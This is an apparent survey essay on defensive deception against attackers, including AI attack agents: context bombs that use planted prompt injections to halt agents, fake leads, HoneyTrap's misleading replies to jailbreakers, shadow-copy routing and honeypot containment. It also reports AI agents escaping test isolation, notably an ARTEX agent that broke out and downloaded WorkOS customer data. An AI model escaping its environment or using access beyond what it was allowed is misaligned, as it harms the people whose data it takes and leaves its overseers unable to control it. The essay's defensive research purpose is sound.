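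The clean account had no decoys, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy that contained it. An ordinary decoy probably wouldn't have had this effect. In Tracebit's next study, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries in place, although the models were not all the same.

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that the technique works only against agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run unguarded models on their own computers. Tracebit had not tested such models. The results for the Chinese models may be especially fragile, since the researchers reached them through Chinese providers. In Tracebit's example run, an error message from DeepSeek's service ended the attack. An attacker who ran the same model privately might not encounter the service's filter.

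One reader replied to Schneier that a model without guardrails might be even easier to manipulate with planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues note, though, that developers increasingly train models and build attack programs to resist prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, the UK's NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, because language models don't separate data from instructions. Another of Schneier's readers expected attackers to look at their logs, see why the agent had stopped and filter out the planted text.

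A context bomb can also stop the defender's own AI agents. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the organisation doesn't use, and putting it where an agent with a specific job has no reason to look. Ghifiardi's legitimate agent used a planted key even though it already had the right one, which suggests that careful placement won't always be enough.

### False leads for the same agents

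The follow-up study in October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), tested nine techniques that relied on false leads and wasted work. It excluded runs that ended in a refusal, so its results don't depend on the guardrails that Schneier expects attackers to remove. The techniques were tested separately and together against seven models, in 773 runs of up to two hours. With all nine in place, runs that reached at least one objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70.

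Giving an agent encrypted files to crack slowed it down without stopping it. GLM 5.3 normally took 4 minutes to reach its first objective. With the encrypted files it took 31 minutes, but it still reached an objective in all ten runs. These traps are fixed and need no language model, so the defender doesn't pay each time an agent falls for one.

In another technique, the researchers planted a fake penetration test report saying that the real targets were canaries. This report alone reduced successful runs across four of the models from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the warning and gave up on systems they could have broken into.

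GPT-6 Astra was much harder to deceive. Against all nine techniques together, it took 81 minutes per run instead of 9, and its average bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77, but it still reached an objective in eight of ten runs. Tracebit's companion page, *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, reports that Astra reached its objectives sooner when the fake report was present. The fake report calls the real targets decoys, so a sceptical reader can use it to find them, which may explain the result.

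Tracebit found that more capable models were generally harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in the training data for new models. Its fixed traps may therefore become less effective in the same way as those of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues.

### False answers to chatbot users

Deceptive replies can also protect a language model from users who try to jailbreak it. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of them, that gets a chatbot to produce something its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks begin with innocent questions and work gradually towards the forbidden request. If the model refuses, the attacker learns which wording failed and can avoid it in the next attempt.

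*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving suspected attackers the impression that they are making progress. The system assigns four roles to language models. One delays the conversation with vague replies, and another gives answers that sound helpful but contain nothing the attacker can use. A third records the attacker's methods, and the last adjusts the strength of the response as the conversation goes on.

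The test of the system used 100 jailbreak conversations of three to ten turns. On average, 6 to 14 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 11 to 31 per cent under GoalPriority, the best overall of the four existing defences tested. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1, all old by 2026, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

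Automated jailbreak programs often use another model to judge whether an attempt has worked, so a response wrongly judged successful could make the program stop. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Soosahabi and Namsani suggesting that misdirection can limit such attacks, under certain assumptions about the judge. The benefit would be much smaller if the judge could detect empty answers.

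HoneyTrap has to classify each user as an attacker or not, which is scoping by policy. It can't rely on location, as a honeypot does, because attackers and honest users use the same chatbot, and an attacker's early questions may be identical to an honest user's. One step in an attack that Li and colleagues describe is a question about whether presidents have faced accusations of substance abuse, which a history student might also ask.

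A system that deceives suspected attackers can easily mislead more honest users than attackers. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, and the system recognises 95 per cent of these but wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the others. In a million conversations, it would mislead 950 attackers and almost 10,000 honest users.

A mistaken refusal is annoying, but the user knows about it and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A user who receives a deliberately evasive answer may think it is the best one available. If the question is about a dangerous combination of medicines, for example, an evasive answer could do more harm than a refusal.

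Li and colleagues say that their system wastes attackers' resources without affecting harmless queries. Their test data included 100 harmless conversations, but they took the tasks from general collections of writing, mathematics, coding and similar exercises, which a system is unlikely to mistake for attacks. A better test would use honest questions about drugs, weapons or political scandals.

### False information that leaves the exchange

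A tarpit delays only the attacker, but people and programs can copy a false statement and pass it on. A confined countermeasure may let an attacker leave with a mistaken belief, and nothing then prevents that belief from spreading to people who never contacted the defender.

False information from a deceptive response usually reaches the agent's operator first. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) says that traps by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues cause agents to report incorrect findings to their operators, and ARTEX has reported fake secrets in the same way. The defender wants this if the operator is a criminal, but if the operator is an authorised tester, a client may receive a report that describes weaknesses in a computer that doesn't exist and omits real ones. An organisation can avoid this in its own tests by telling the testers about its decoys, although this makes the test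 less realistic.

A false reply can also lead the agent to attack another organisation, for example if a decoy invents an address for a database server and that address belongs to the organisation. A defender can prevent this by using only addresses that don't reach anything outside its own network. In the laboratory, Ghifiardi used only internal addresses and addresses reserved for documentation.

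Some website owners want their false information to spread. They hope companies will collect it and train language models on it, making the models' answers worse. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* reports that a small number of publishers and online shops are testing this, along with mazes and proof-of-work. Simon Wistow, a co-founder of the content delivery company Fastly, told Digiday that the purpose is to make large-scale scraping uneconomic. He said some large online shops had seen initial success, but gave no figures.

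Wistow denied that this adds to misinformation, arguing that the pages contain plausible nonsense and don't promote a political story. He sees nonsense in a model's answers as a sign that its developer took material without paying. But the person who reads the wrong answer may have had no part in the developer's decision to scrape the site, and can't tell where the error came from.

It is unclear how often any of this material reaches a model, and Digiday cites no measurement. In Silvers's experiment, crawlers from OpenAI and Anthropic downloaded enormous numbers of pages about an invented company, but the experiment does not show whether the developers used any of them for training. Frederick Jahn, a co-founder of Centennal, told Digiday that stealthy crawlers often aren't served the false pages, because the website fails to recognise them as bots. If so, crawlers that identify themselves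 honestly are likely to collect most of the false pages.

The harm a false statement does after it leaves the exchange depends mainly on its subject. A fake password for a decoy server is useless to anyone who isn't trying to break in, and a criminal who sells it only sends more intruders to the decoy. But a false statement about medicine or history can mislead anyone who reads it. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth avoids this problem by using accurate pages, which waste a crawler's time without teaching anything false to a model trained on them.

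## How sandboxes and shadow copies contain an attack

Nothing inside a sandbox can reach the outside, so an attack can succeed completely there and still do no damage. A false reply protects a system only while the attacker believes it, but a sandbox works even if the attacker recognizes it. The attacker may lose no time, money or computing power. Tarpits and puzzles make an attack slower or more expensive, which an attacker with enough patience or money can overcome, but neither resource helps if the attacker's commands never reach the real system.

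The defender has to get the attack into the sandbox and keep its effects from getting out. Computer scientists started with the second problem.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to any program except the one that called it. Suppose a customer gives private financial records to someone else's program. The program must read the records to do its job, but the customer doesn't want the program's owner to see them.

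The program could save the records and hand them over the next time its owner runs it. It could also hide information in something it is allowed to send, such as the bill. The hardest leaks to stop use covert channels, routes that nobody designed for communication. For example, the program could compute for one second to signal a 1 and sleep for one second to signal a 0, while another program on the same computer measures how busy the processor is.

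Forbidding the program to call any other program would close many of these routes, but Hook (2007) calls total isolation impractical in his lecture slides *Confinement*. Most useful programs need files, a network or at least an operating system. Lampson therefore let a confined program call others if each one was trustworthy or also confined. A sandbox has to meet the same requirement, because it is only as secure as the outside software it relies on, such as the program that runs its virtual machines.

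### Why research honeypots let some traffic out

Honeypot operators have to stop both damage and information from getting out. An attacker who takes over a honeypot that runs real software can use it to send spam or attack other people from the operator's network.

The safest rule would block every outgoing packet. But *Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm* (Vrable, Ma and colleagues, 2005) points out that most attacks would then fail before they began, because a server must send a packet to accept a TCP connection. A slightly looser rule lets the honeypot answer incoming packets but not contact anyone else. This would fit the definition of a confined countermeasure, but researchers would learn little from it, because much malware does nothing interesting after infecting a machine until it contacts its controller and gets instructions.

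Researchers therefore let some traffic out and accept some risk to third parties. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2005) describes limiting that risk with a gateway called Honeywall, placed between the honeypots and everyone else. By default, it limits each honeypot to opening 15 TCP connections a day. It also checks outgoing packets against a list of known attacks, and can drop a matching packet or alter it so that the attack fails. Altering the packet is harder for an attacker to notice than dropping it.

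Both methods leave gaps. A new worm that isn't on the list could still use the 15 connections to infect other machines. An attacker can also detect the limit by opening connections until they stop working. The Honeynet Project says its controls reduce risk but don't eliminate it, and lets each operator decide how much risk to accept.

Limiting each honeypot's outbound connections is less useful when there are many honeypots. Vrable and colleagues' Potemkin system imitated more than 64,000 machines on a handful of servers. If all of them were infected and each opened 15 connections a day, they would try to reach outside machines 960,000 times a day.

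Potemkin uses a method called reflection. When a honeypot tries to contact an outside address and the gateway classifies this as unsafe, the gateway sends the packet back into the system, where another virtual machine takes on that address and replies. A worm can then spread between the virtual machines as if they were hosts on the internet.

Reflection created a new way to harm outsiders. Suppose two outside computers infect two honeypots with different worms, and each worm then spreads to the other's honeypot. Each honeypot can still reply to the computer that first infected it, so it may send that computer the second worm. Vrable and colleagues argued that an existing infection on a computer does not justify adding another. They kept the worms apart by giving each new contact from outside its own imitation of the internet. Researchers could then observe interactions between worms, such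 as Nimda's use of back doors left by CodeRedII, only if they chose to mix particular worms.

### What malware did inside GQ

A malware laboratory deliberately runs hostile programs, often for weeks. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes one that its researchers had operated for six years. They first cut each new sample off from the internet and sent its traffic to a "sink server", which accepted any connection without giving meaningful answers. They studied what the sample tried to do, allowed only the traffic that seemed to carry its instructions, and ran it again, repeating this until the sample worked and its attacks stayed inside the laboratory.

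In one activity report, a spam program called Grum made 682 connections to its command server over the internet. It also tried to open about 145,000 mail connections, all of which GQ sent to a mail server inside the laboratory.

The rules had to be narrow because the researchers could be wrong about what malware would do. In 2008 they were running part of the Storm botnet, in which some infected machines only relayed instructions. Published articles often described these relays as harmless. In June the sink server began receiving attempts to log in to other people's websites with known passwords, download a page and upload it again with malicious code added. A looser rule based on those articles would have let the attacks through.

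A year later, the Waledac spam program stopped working because the laboratory's mail server didn't send the same greeting as Google's. The researchers allowed a single test message to reach Gmail. Waledac identified itself to mail servers with an unusual word that Google recognised, and the laboratory's addresses soon appeared on a public blocklist. The researchers stopped allowing even test messages. They later had their own mail server fetch the real server's greeting and send it to the malware.

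The researchers behind Botlab, a similar laboratory, had concluded that the problem could not be solved. They stopped running new samples because even a harmless-looking command might cause infected machines elsewhere to attack someone. Kreibich and colleagues believed that they could prevent harm as long as they could tell a sample's attacks from its instructions, though they accepted that strict rules might stop the sample from working.

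Dependence on outside machines also makes experiments hard to repeat. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti note in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that a command server, which the laboratory doesn't control, can change what the malware does from one run to the next.

GQ's designers assumed that malware couldn't break out of its virtual machine. In 2026, AI agents escaped from environments meant to isolate them, so a sandbox operator can't take this for granted.

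### Moving an attacker to a copy of the service

A honeypot or laboratory contains only the attacks that come to it. To protect a real service, the defender has to move the attacker from the service into the sandbox. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites two earlier designs for this. A shadow honeypot (2005) sends abnormal-looking traffic to a closely monitored copy of the service. A honey-patch (2014) fixes a known weakness but keeps watching for attempts to exploit it, and moves anyone who tries into a decoy that supplies false information.

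A honey-patch responds to attempted exploits, which are a clear sign of an attack because honest users have little reason to send them. But the defender must already know about the weakness. A shadow honeypot can act against unknown attacks, though it needs a detector that can tell abnormal traffic from normal.

The 2026 study applied the idea to LLM agents and replaced the trained detector with a plan that a language model writes in advance. Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents prepare the plan for each application:

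1. An analyst agent reads the application's code and settings and sends requests to a test copy. It lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely, with the kind of attack to expect at each. Nobody tells it about any known vulnerability.
2. A designer agent reads the analyst's description and list, but not the code. It writes decoy pages, fake endpoints (addresses through which programs would use the application), hints that lead to them, and honeytokens.
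3. Ordinary program code checks the plan. For example, each decoy page must have an address that doesn't exist in the real application, so that the decoys don't replace anything that people use.

Preparing a plan typically cost between $2.00 and $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes. No language model runs on the defender's side during an attack. A router, which is a fixed program in front of the application, follows the plan and puts each client in one of three states.

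| State | What puts a client there | Which copy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Every client starts here | Real application |
| Suspect | A request that resembles an attack, or five "not found" errors within twenty requests | Real application |
| Confirmed | Using a honeytoken, opening a decoy page or fake endpoint, or sending an attack to a place on the analyst's list | Shadow copy |

A client can move down this table but never back up. The shadow copy is a clone of the application with its own network, storage and secret data. It answers the request that confirmed the client as an attacker and every new request after that. The router also delays deceptive answers by two to four seconds, which adds a small tarpit.

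AgentSnare and AgentTrap left the real weakness reachable, so a larger budget let the agent make more calls to attack it. With one-way routing, if the router confirms a client at request *c*, the exploit must finish within the first *c* − 1 requests. The total budget no longer matters as long as the router keeps recognising the client.

### How many attacks reached the real application

The first two experiments used 40 applications with critical vulnerabilities from CVE-Bench. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its language model. For the third experiment, the researchers built 20 new tasks with vulnerabilities and applications that had not been used to design the defence.

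The attackers received only the application's address and a list of eight goals, such as reading a secret file or logging in as administrator. Achieving any one of them counted as a success. Their instructions didn't indicate whether a defence was present, but always included a warning to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, static plan | Exploit worked only on the shadow |
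|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is the least independent, because the researchers developed the defence on these tasks, the designer agent's instructions contained observations of this attacker, and the same model planned the defence. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only attacker to get through the static plan. It exploited four applications, and in a fifth case obtained the real secret before the router confirmed it.

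The two ARTEX experiments give stronger evidence, although the first experiment's result of zero compromises covers fewer than 40 tasks. One application never started, the setup failed for another, and the researchers excluded seven runs in which ARTEX broke the rules by using a web tool. As a result, five of the 20 applications that ARTEX had broken into without a defence have no valid run with the static plan. None of the seven excluded runs compromised the real application either.

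Across both task sets, this leaves 30 applications that ARTEX compromised without a defence and that also have a valid defended run. ARTEX compromised none of them with the static plan in place. If its true success rate were 11.6 per cent, the chance of no successes in 30 attempts would be 0.884^30, or about 2.5 per cent. The results therefore rule out a high success rate on these tasks, but ARTEX could still break in occasionally.

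Each result also comes from one run per task and configuration. LLM agents' behavior varies between runs, so ARTEX might succeed on a second attempt at the same application.

The researchers also tested an augmented version, in which a language model added new decoys to the shadow during the attack and the router had extra rules for confirming clients. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded once against this version, down from five times, a difference that could be due to chance. ARTEX still had no successes. The language model cost nearly $2 per attacked run and could hardly make the real application safer, because it started work only after the client had moved to the shadow.

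### Why the exploits still worked

A defence can reduce break-ins by making exploits harder to find or by sending working exploits somewhere harmless. The ARTEX experiments could distinguish these effects because the same grading program checked both the real application and its shadow copy. If the decoys had mainly confused ARTEX, it would have exploited fewer applications on either copy, whereas if the router had mainly diverted its attacks, successes on the shadow would have replaced successes on the real application.

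The results mostly support the second explanation. With the static plan, ARTEX exploited the shadow in 26 of the 51 valid runs and never exploited the real application. It exploited the shadows of 22 of the 30 applications it had broken into without a defence. The shadow contained the same weakness as the real application, so an exploit for one also worked on the other.

The decoys may also have made exploitation a little harder. On the new tasks, ARTEX succeeded 15 times without a defence and 12 times on the shadow. The difference could easily be due to chance, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a real effect. The defended runs also had a limit of 25 minutes instead of 20, which may have helped ARTEX or only compensated for the router's delays.

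Moving an attack to a clone, unlike stopping it, can let the attacker discover a weakness that also exists in the real application, even if the stolen data is worthless. The attacker could then return under a new identity, start in the normal state, and try the exploit on the real application at once. The defender can use its recording of the exploit to find and fix the weakness, but has to do so before the attacker returns.

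The study doesn't show that moving the attacker is better than blocking it, because the researchers didn't test a version that refused every request after confirmation. Such a version should have protected the real application equally well in these experiments, since both versions would treat the client the same way before confirmation and neither would let a new request reach the real application afterwards. The low numbers of break-ins therefore reflect how early the router recognised the attackers, and are weak evidence of the shadow's value.

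The shadow's main advantage over blocking would be that the attacker has less reason to come back. A blocked attacker knows to try something else, as Cloudflare found with crawlers, whereas one whose exploit works on a convincing copy may think the attack has succeeded. Testing this would require attackers that can change their identity, which the ones in this study couldn't do.

### Fake secrets in ARTEX's reports

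The number of break-ins also says nothing about whether the attackers believed what they found. To measure this, the researchers checked whether ARTEX's results contained one of the fake secrets that they had planted. Including the augmented version, there were 110 valid ARTEX runs with a defence in place:

- In 30, ARTEX reported a fake secret as a genuine finding.
- In 7, it recorded the fake secret but its findings or report expressed doubt.
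- In 18, the fake secret appeared only in the raw output of its tools.
- In the other 55, the researchers' program extracted no planted fake secret.

In 20 of the 30 runs with a false finding, ARTEX had no working exploit on either copy. Its operator would have received a report of a stolen secret when the agent had only found bait.

ARTEX's doubts came from checking whether replies were consistent. In one run, it found that a debugging endpoint returned the same secret for every request, even one that pointed to a closed port. AgentSnare's ledger is meant to prevent such contradictions, which fixed replies can't always avoid.

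In five runs, ARTEX labelled one item a decoy or trap but reported another fake secret as genuine in the same report. In one of these runs, it concluded that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine.

The counts are approximate. The program extracted only one value from each run, so it could miss other false findings. The judgments about whether ARTEX had expressed doubt come from a single pass made with the help of a language model, and nobody classified the reports independently.

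The router acts when an attacker touches a decoy or sends an attack to a place on the analyst's list, even if the attacker doesn't believe the decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, but the static plan reduced its break-ins from 26 to 5.

### Requests that arrive before confirmation

The real application answers everything a client sends until the router confirms that the client is an attacker. In the ARTEX experiments, the median confirmation came at the sixth request (after 27 seconds) on the CVE-Bench tasks and at the fifth (after 20 seconds) on the new tasks. In two of the 51 valid runs with the static plan, ARTEX sent requests containing attacks to the real application before confirmation, seven in one run and four in the other, but none succeeded.

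In 28 of the 51 runs, the router confirmed ARTEX because ARTEX sent an attack to a place on the analyst's list. The router confirmed it through a fake endpoint in 15 runs and through another decoy in 8. Most confirmations therefore depended on scoping by policy, which meant recognising hostile behaviour at a real part of the application, rather than on decoys or honeytokens. An honest visitor might also use that part of the application, so the router has to tell the two apart by the content of the request.

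The analyst's list included the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. Of the other 17 plans, six covered applications that ARTEX had broken into without a defence and where it also had a valid run against the static plan. The defence worked in all six because ARTEX explored widely, and it touched a decoy or attacked a different place on the list before it found the real weakness.

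In one of these runs, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an upload address that didn't exist. The resulting errors made it a suspect, but the static plan has no rule for confirming a client that merely persists. The router confirmed it only when ARTEX opened a decoy page, 133 seconds into the attack. Ten more requests to the same nonexistent address were already on their way to the real application.

An attacker who already knows the weakness doesn't need to explore. For the six easiest new tasks, the researchers' exploits took only two or three requests. The defence would work against such an attacker only if the exploit itself triggered confirmation, which is much less likely when the analyst has overlooked the weak point.

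The tests also avoided a problem the honeypot operators had faced, because the researchers left out of the new tasks any attack in which the application has to contact the attacker's machine. Blocking such a connection may reveal that something is wrong, but allowing it may let the attacker reach third parties through the shadow.

The most artificial part of the experiments was how the router identified clients. Each attacker had its own entrance to the application, called a listener, so the router could attribute every request correctly. On the open internet, many clients share an entrance, so the router would have to tell them apart by session or address.

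If the router identified attackers by session, its effect would end with the exchange, as the definition of a confined countermeasure requires, but an attacker could return to the real application by starting a new session. If it identified them by address, an attacker would need a new address to escape, but the confirmed state would outlast the exchange, like a permanent block, and could send the next person who used that address to the shadow copy too.

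## When the burden falls on someone other than the attacker

Confined countermeasures, including shadow copies, can burden the wrong person because they act on whoever starts the interaction. An attacker can forge the return address on a request, work through a stranger's machine or share an address with hundreds of other people. Some initiators only look hostile, and some are AI agents attacking systems that their operators never meant them to touch.

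### Forged return addresses

A server sends its reply to the return address on the request, and the sender can write any address there. In *Amplification Hell*, Rossow explains how amplification attacks exploit this in services that use UDP, a protocol that sends data without first opening a connection. The attacker sends small requests with the victim's return address to a public server, called an amplifier. The server doesn't check the address, so it sends its much longer answers to the victim. If each answer is 100 times as long as the request, an attacker who sends 10 megabits a second can flood the victim with 1 gigabit a second.

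A decoy that answers UDP requests can become an amplifier too. In *AmpPot*, Krämer, Krupp and colleagues (2015) deliberately built such a decoy to study amplification attacks. It imitated services such as DNS, which looks up internet addresses, and NTP, which sets computers' clocks. Attackers abused all 21 decoys within 24 hours of their launch, and the decoys recorded more than 1.5 million attacks in the first five months of 2015. RIPE Labs' *Honeypot Based Monitoring of Amplification DDoS Attacks* reports that when its researchers later added imitation Memcached database software to their decoys, attackers were using it within days.

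AmpPot had to answer people who were searching for amplifiers without joining in their attacks. Search requests and attack requests usually looked the same, but an attack sends a steady stream of them, whereas about 94 per cent of searchers sent an average of fewer than two packets to each address. If more than ten requests a minute arrived from one address, AmpPot stopped answering it and the other 255 addresses in the same block. It resumed answering them after an hour if the requests had stopped.

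This limit makes the harm small but doesn't remove it. If every reply were a single packet of 1,500 bytes, the 21 honeypots together would send a victim about 315 kilobytes before they stopped. Some NTP requests produce dozens of packets, which would raise the total to several megabytes. By comparison, the 2013 attack on the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus delivered about 37 gigabytes a second. Four victims wrote to Krämer and colleagues, and none claimed any damage after hearing what the honeypots were for.

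The researchers also considered putting an explanatory note in every reply, but decided against it because attackers would have recognised the decoys at once and victims of a flood rarely read individual packets.

AmpPot blocks the victim's address, because the attacker forges it as the source of the requests. This does no harm, because nobody needs a decoy's answers. If a real DNS server used the same rule, an attacker could cut someone off from it by forging eleven requests from their address.

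The log also shows the victim instead of the attacker, so the defender at least knows whom to warn. In a trial with a Japanese internet provider, the honeypots and the provider's own system both detected 56 attacks. The honeypots detected 43 of these first, by an average of 39 seconds.

To find the attacker, researchers can trace the search for amplifiers, because whoever searches has to give a genuine return address to receive the answers. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) reports that AmpPot later had about 70 addresses but answered from only about 30, so that researchers could link an attack to an earlier search by checking which honeypots that search had revealed.

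A completed TCP handshake removes most of the risk from forged addresses. When a server accepts a connection, it sends a packet containing one of about 4.3 billion possible numbers, and the client must acknowledge that number in its next packet. An attacker who forged the return address never receives the number and has almost no chance of guessing it. The victim, who owns the forged address, receives only the server's acceptance packet, which is about as small as the forged request, though an ordinary server may resend it a few times.

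Endlessh, web mazes, browser puzzles and shadow copies all act after the handshake, so an attacker can't direct them at a third party by forging that party's address. LaBrea keeps no record of handshakes and presumably answers some forged packets, but its replies are no larger than the packets it receives. Honeypots are more likely to harm a third party if they raise an alert for a UDP packet or an unfinished connection, because the alert may identify the owner of a forged address as the attacker.

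### Hijacked machines and home connections

A handshake proves that a machine at the return address answered, but not who controls that machine. In February 2024, Microsoft asked the internet provider Comcast about six addresses linked to a break-in by Midnight Blizzard, a group connected to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Hindustan Times' *How Hackers Found a Back Door Into the American Living Room* reports that the addresses belonged to Comcast customers whose connections were part of a residential proxy network, which rents out access to other people's home internet so that a renter's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household.

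*How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) lists streaming boxes, digital picture frames, phone apps and pirated games among the products that contain the proxy software. HotHardware's *17 Million Devices Just Got Rescued From A Massive Global Botnet* says that the owners typically don't know this, although some have unwittingly agreed to share their connection in the terms of a free app.

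In May 2026, Dutch police and a hosting provider shut down the servers behind Asocks, a proxy network that had infected at least 17 million devices. Customers could rent a proxy for $5 to $15 a month, according to Tech Times' *Botnet Takedown Dismantled 200 Servers* (2026). The software remains on the devices, so a new operator could enrol them again. Another network, IPidea, recovered nearly half its strength within hours of a disruption in January, according to SC Media's *Botnets powered by residential proxy networks are growing*.

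Who bears the cost of a countermeasure depends on where the attacker's program runs:

| Where the program runs | What a held connection ties up | Whose processor solves a puzzle | Who pays for a language model's wasted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm on a hijacked machine | The worm's thread and a little of the owner's memory | The owner's | Nobody |
| Attacker's computer, through a home proxy | The attacker's program and a little memory on the home device | The attacker's | Usually the attacker |
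| Agent on a hijacked server, with a stolen key to a language model | The agent and a little of the server's memory | The server owner's | The owner of the key |

A tarpit therefore places very little burden on the owner of a hijacked machine in any of these cases. Griffioen's study of Mirai found no measurable harm to the trapped routers. A maze that serves its pages promptly can burden a household more, because every page passes through the home connection twice, once coming in and once going out to the attacker. Silvers's peak traffic works out to about 125 kilobytes a page before compression. A crawler that fetched 10,000 such pages through one home could use up to 2.5 gigabytes of the household's data allowance.

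A puzzle works better against an attacker who uses a household's connection as a proxy than against a worm, because the proxy only passes data along and the attacker's own computer has to solve the puzzle. False answers also pass through to the attacker without the household seeing them. But blocking the address later affects the household, while the attacker can rent another proxy.

The security research group OALABS described an attacker who used AI agents to break into at least 14 companies. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, he ran the agents on a server he had already broken into, with a copy of Claude taken from a Czech developer. Solving any puzzle the agents met would have used the server owner's processor. If the copy still used the developer's account, the developer would have paid for any effort the agents wasted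 on a decoy.

Attackers who steal keys to language models can shift the cost of much larger attacks to the keys' owners. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an ARTEX campaign that Amazon's decoys detected in October and November 2026, in which attackers stole such keys and used them to search for more. In Tracebit's tests, false leads added about $16 to the average cost of a GPT-6 Astra run. If the attacker used a stolen key, its owner would pay this extra cost, though the unexpected charge might also reveal the theft. The false leads would still use up the attacker's time.

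### Many people behind one address

Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or thousands of people may share one address, because internet providers have too few of the older IPv4 addresses to give every customer one. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that under 2 per cent of active addresses carried more than 40 per cent of the traffic it measured.

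The provider gives each outgoing connection its own port number on the shared address, so a server can tell the connections apart even though it can't tell which customers share an owner or a household.

Suppose 200 subscribers share an IP address and malware has infected one subscriber's computer. If a website responds by requiring everyone at that address to solve a puzzle, it burdens all 200 subscribers, whereas holding only the hostile connections in a tarpit burdens only the subscriber whose computer is infected.

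A limit on requests can be worse for legitimate users than a puzzle. Suppose the website accepts 100 requests a minute from each address, in whatever order they arrive. The infected computer sends 1,000 a minute, and the other 199 subscribers sharing its address send one each. On average, about 83 of the accepted requests come from the malware and 17 from everyone else. The limit protects the server's capacity, but more than 180 legitimate requests fail every minute.

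Websites act on IP addresses because connections don't last. An attacker who leaves a tarpit can open a new connection that looks like anyone else's, and a browser that deletes its cookies looks like a new visitor. A defence that acts on individual connections therefore has to identify the attacker each time. A tarpit on an unused port identifies attackers by where they connect, so it works well even when they share an address with other people. A defence on a real website needs a rule about behaviour, or it must give every visitor a puzzle.

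Even a tarpit can occasionally affect other subscribers who share the attacker's IP address. An address has about 65,000 port numbers, or roughly 325 each for 200 subscribers, and every connection the tarpit holds open occupies one. A scanner with 100 threads would not cause a shortage, but malware that opened thousands of connections and never closed them might, if the provider let all subscribers draw from the same pool of ports without a limit.

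Acting on a whole block of addresses can harm many more bystanders than acting on one. If a real service copied AmpPot's rule and each of the block's 256 addresses served 200 subscribers, a single attacker could cut off 51,200 people.

### Honest clients that look hostile

Sometimes the defender misjudges what a client is doing, even though nobody has hijacked the machine or forged its address. When Nepenthes traps a search engine, for example, it mainly harms the website's owner and people who would have found the site through a search.

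A screen reader reads the text in a page's code aloud to people who can't see the screen. If the designer of a maze hides its links only visually, the screen reader will still announce them, and a blind visitor may follow them. The designer can also mark the links so that screen readers skip them. Puzzles cause problems for people who turn off scripts in their browser, because the browser then can't solve the puzzle.

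Security researchers are especially likely to touch decoys, since they scan addresses that ordinary users have no reason to visit. Krämer and colleagues found that universities and security organisations hosted about 70 per cent of the machines they observed using ZMap, a popular scanning program. One security company divided a scan among about 240 machines, each of which contacted only about 260 of the 65,536 unused addresses that the researchers were watching. A defence that counted requests from each machine might miss this scan, while one that counted requests from all the machines together would detect intense scanning but could not tell from the count that its purpose was harmless.

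A tarpit slows such a survey, and a false reply can add a nonexistent vulnerable server to its results. If the organisation running the survey uses the results to warn owners, someone may then spend time looking for that server.

Sending an honest user to a fake application can do the most damage. For example, a programmer might paste a line of database code into a company's support form to ask why it doesn't work. If the router misclassifies the code as an attack, it moves her to the shadow copy, which accepts the form and displays a thank-you message. The company never sees her question. The router in the *Gingerbread House* study never moves a client back, so if it identified her on later visits, the copy would also accept her orders, payment details and changes of address without showing an error message.

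An operator could make the confirmed state expire, as AmpPot's block does, or let the user return by logging in again. It could also show an error whenever a user with an established account tries to change something. Each option would also help an attacker, who could wait for the state to expire, log in with a stolen password or notice the unusual error.

### The WorkOS agent

The WorkOS incident is harder to classify because the client did attack, but the person who started it had not meant it to. WorkOS confirmed on 6 November 2026 that the agent had come from a researcher's ARTEX test. Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* reports that an independent firm compared the researcher's records with the company's logs and found that they matched, including the times and contents of the requests. Nobody has published how the agent got out of its test environment.

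The first confirmed access was on 25 October. The agent found an internal sales application that was open to the internet and accepted a predictable password-like credential meant for developers. Nothing limited how much data a client could take. WorkOS discovered the intrusion only on 30 October, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). By then the agent had finished downloading names, email addresses, phone numbers and details of conversations with customers.

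WorkOS has since cut off internet access to its internally developed tools and replaced the credentials for connected services. It now uses ARTEX to look for weaknesses in its own systems, as Help Net Security reports.

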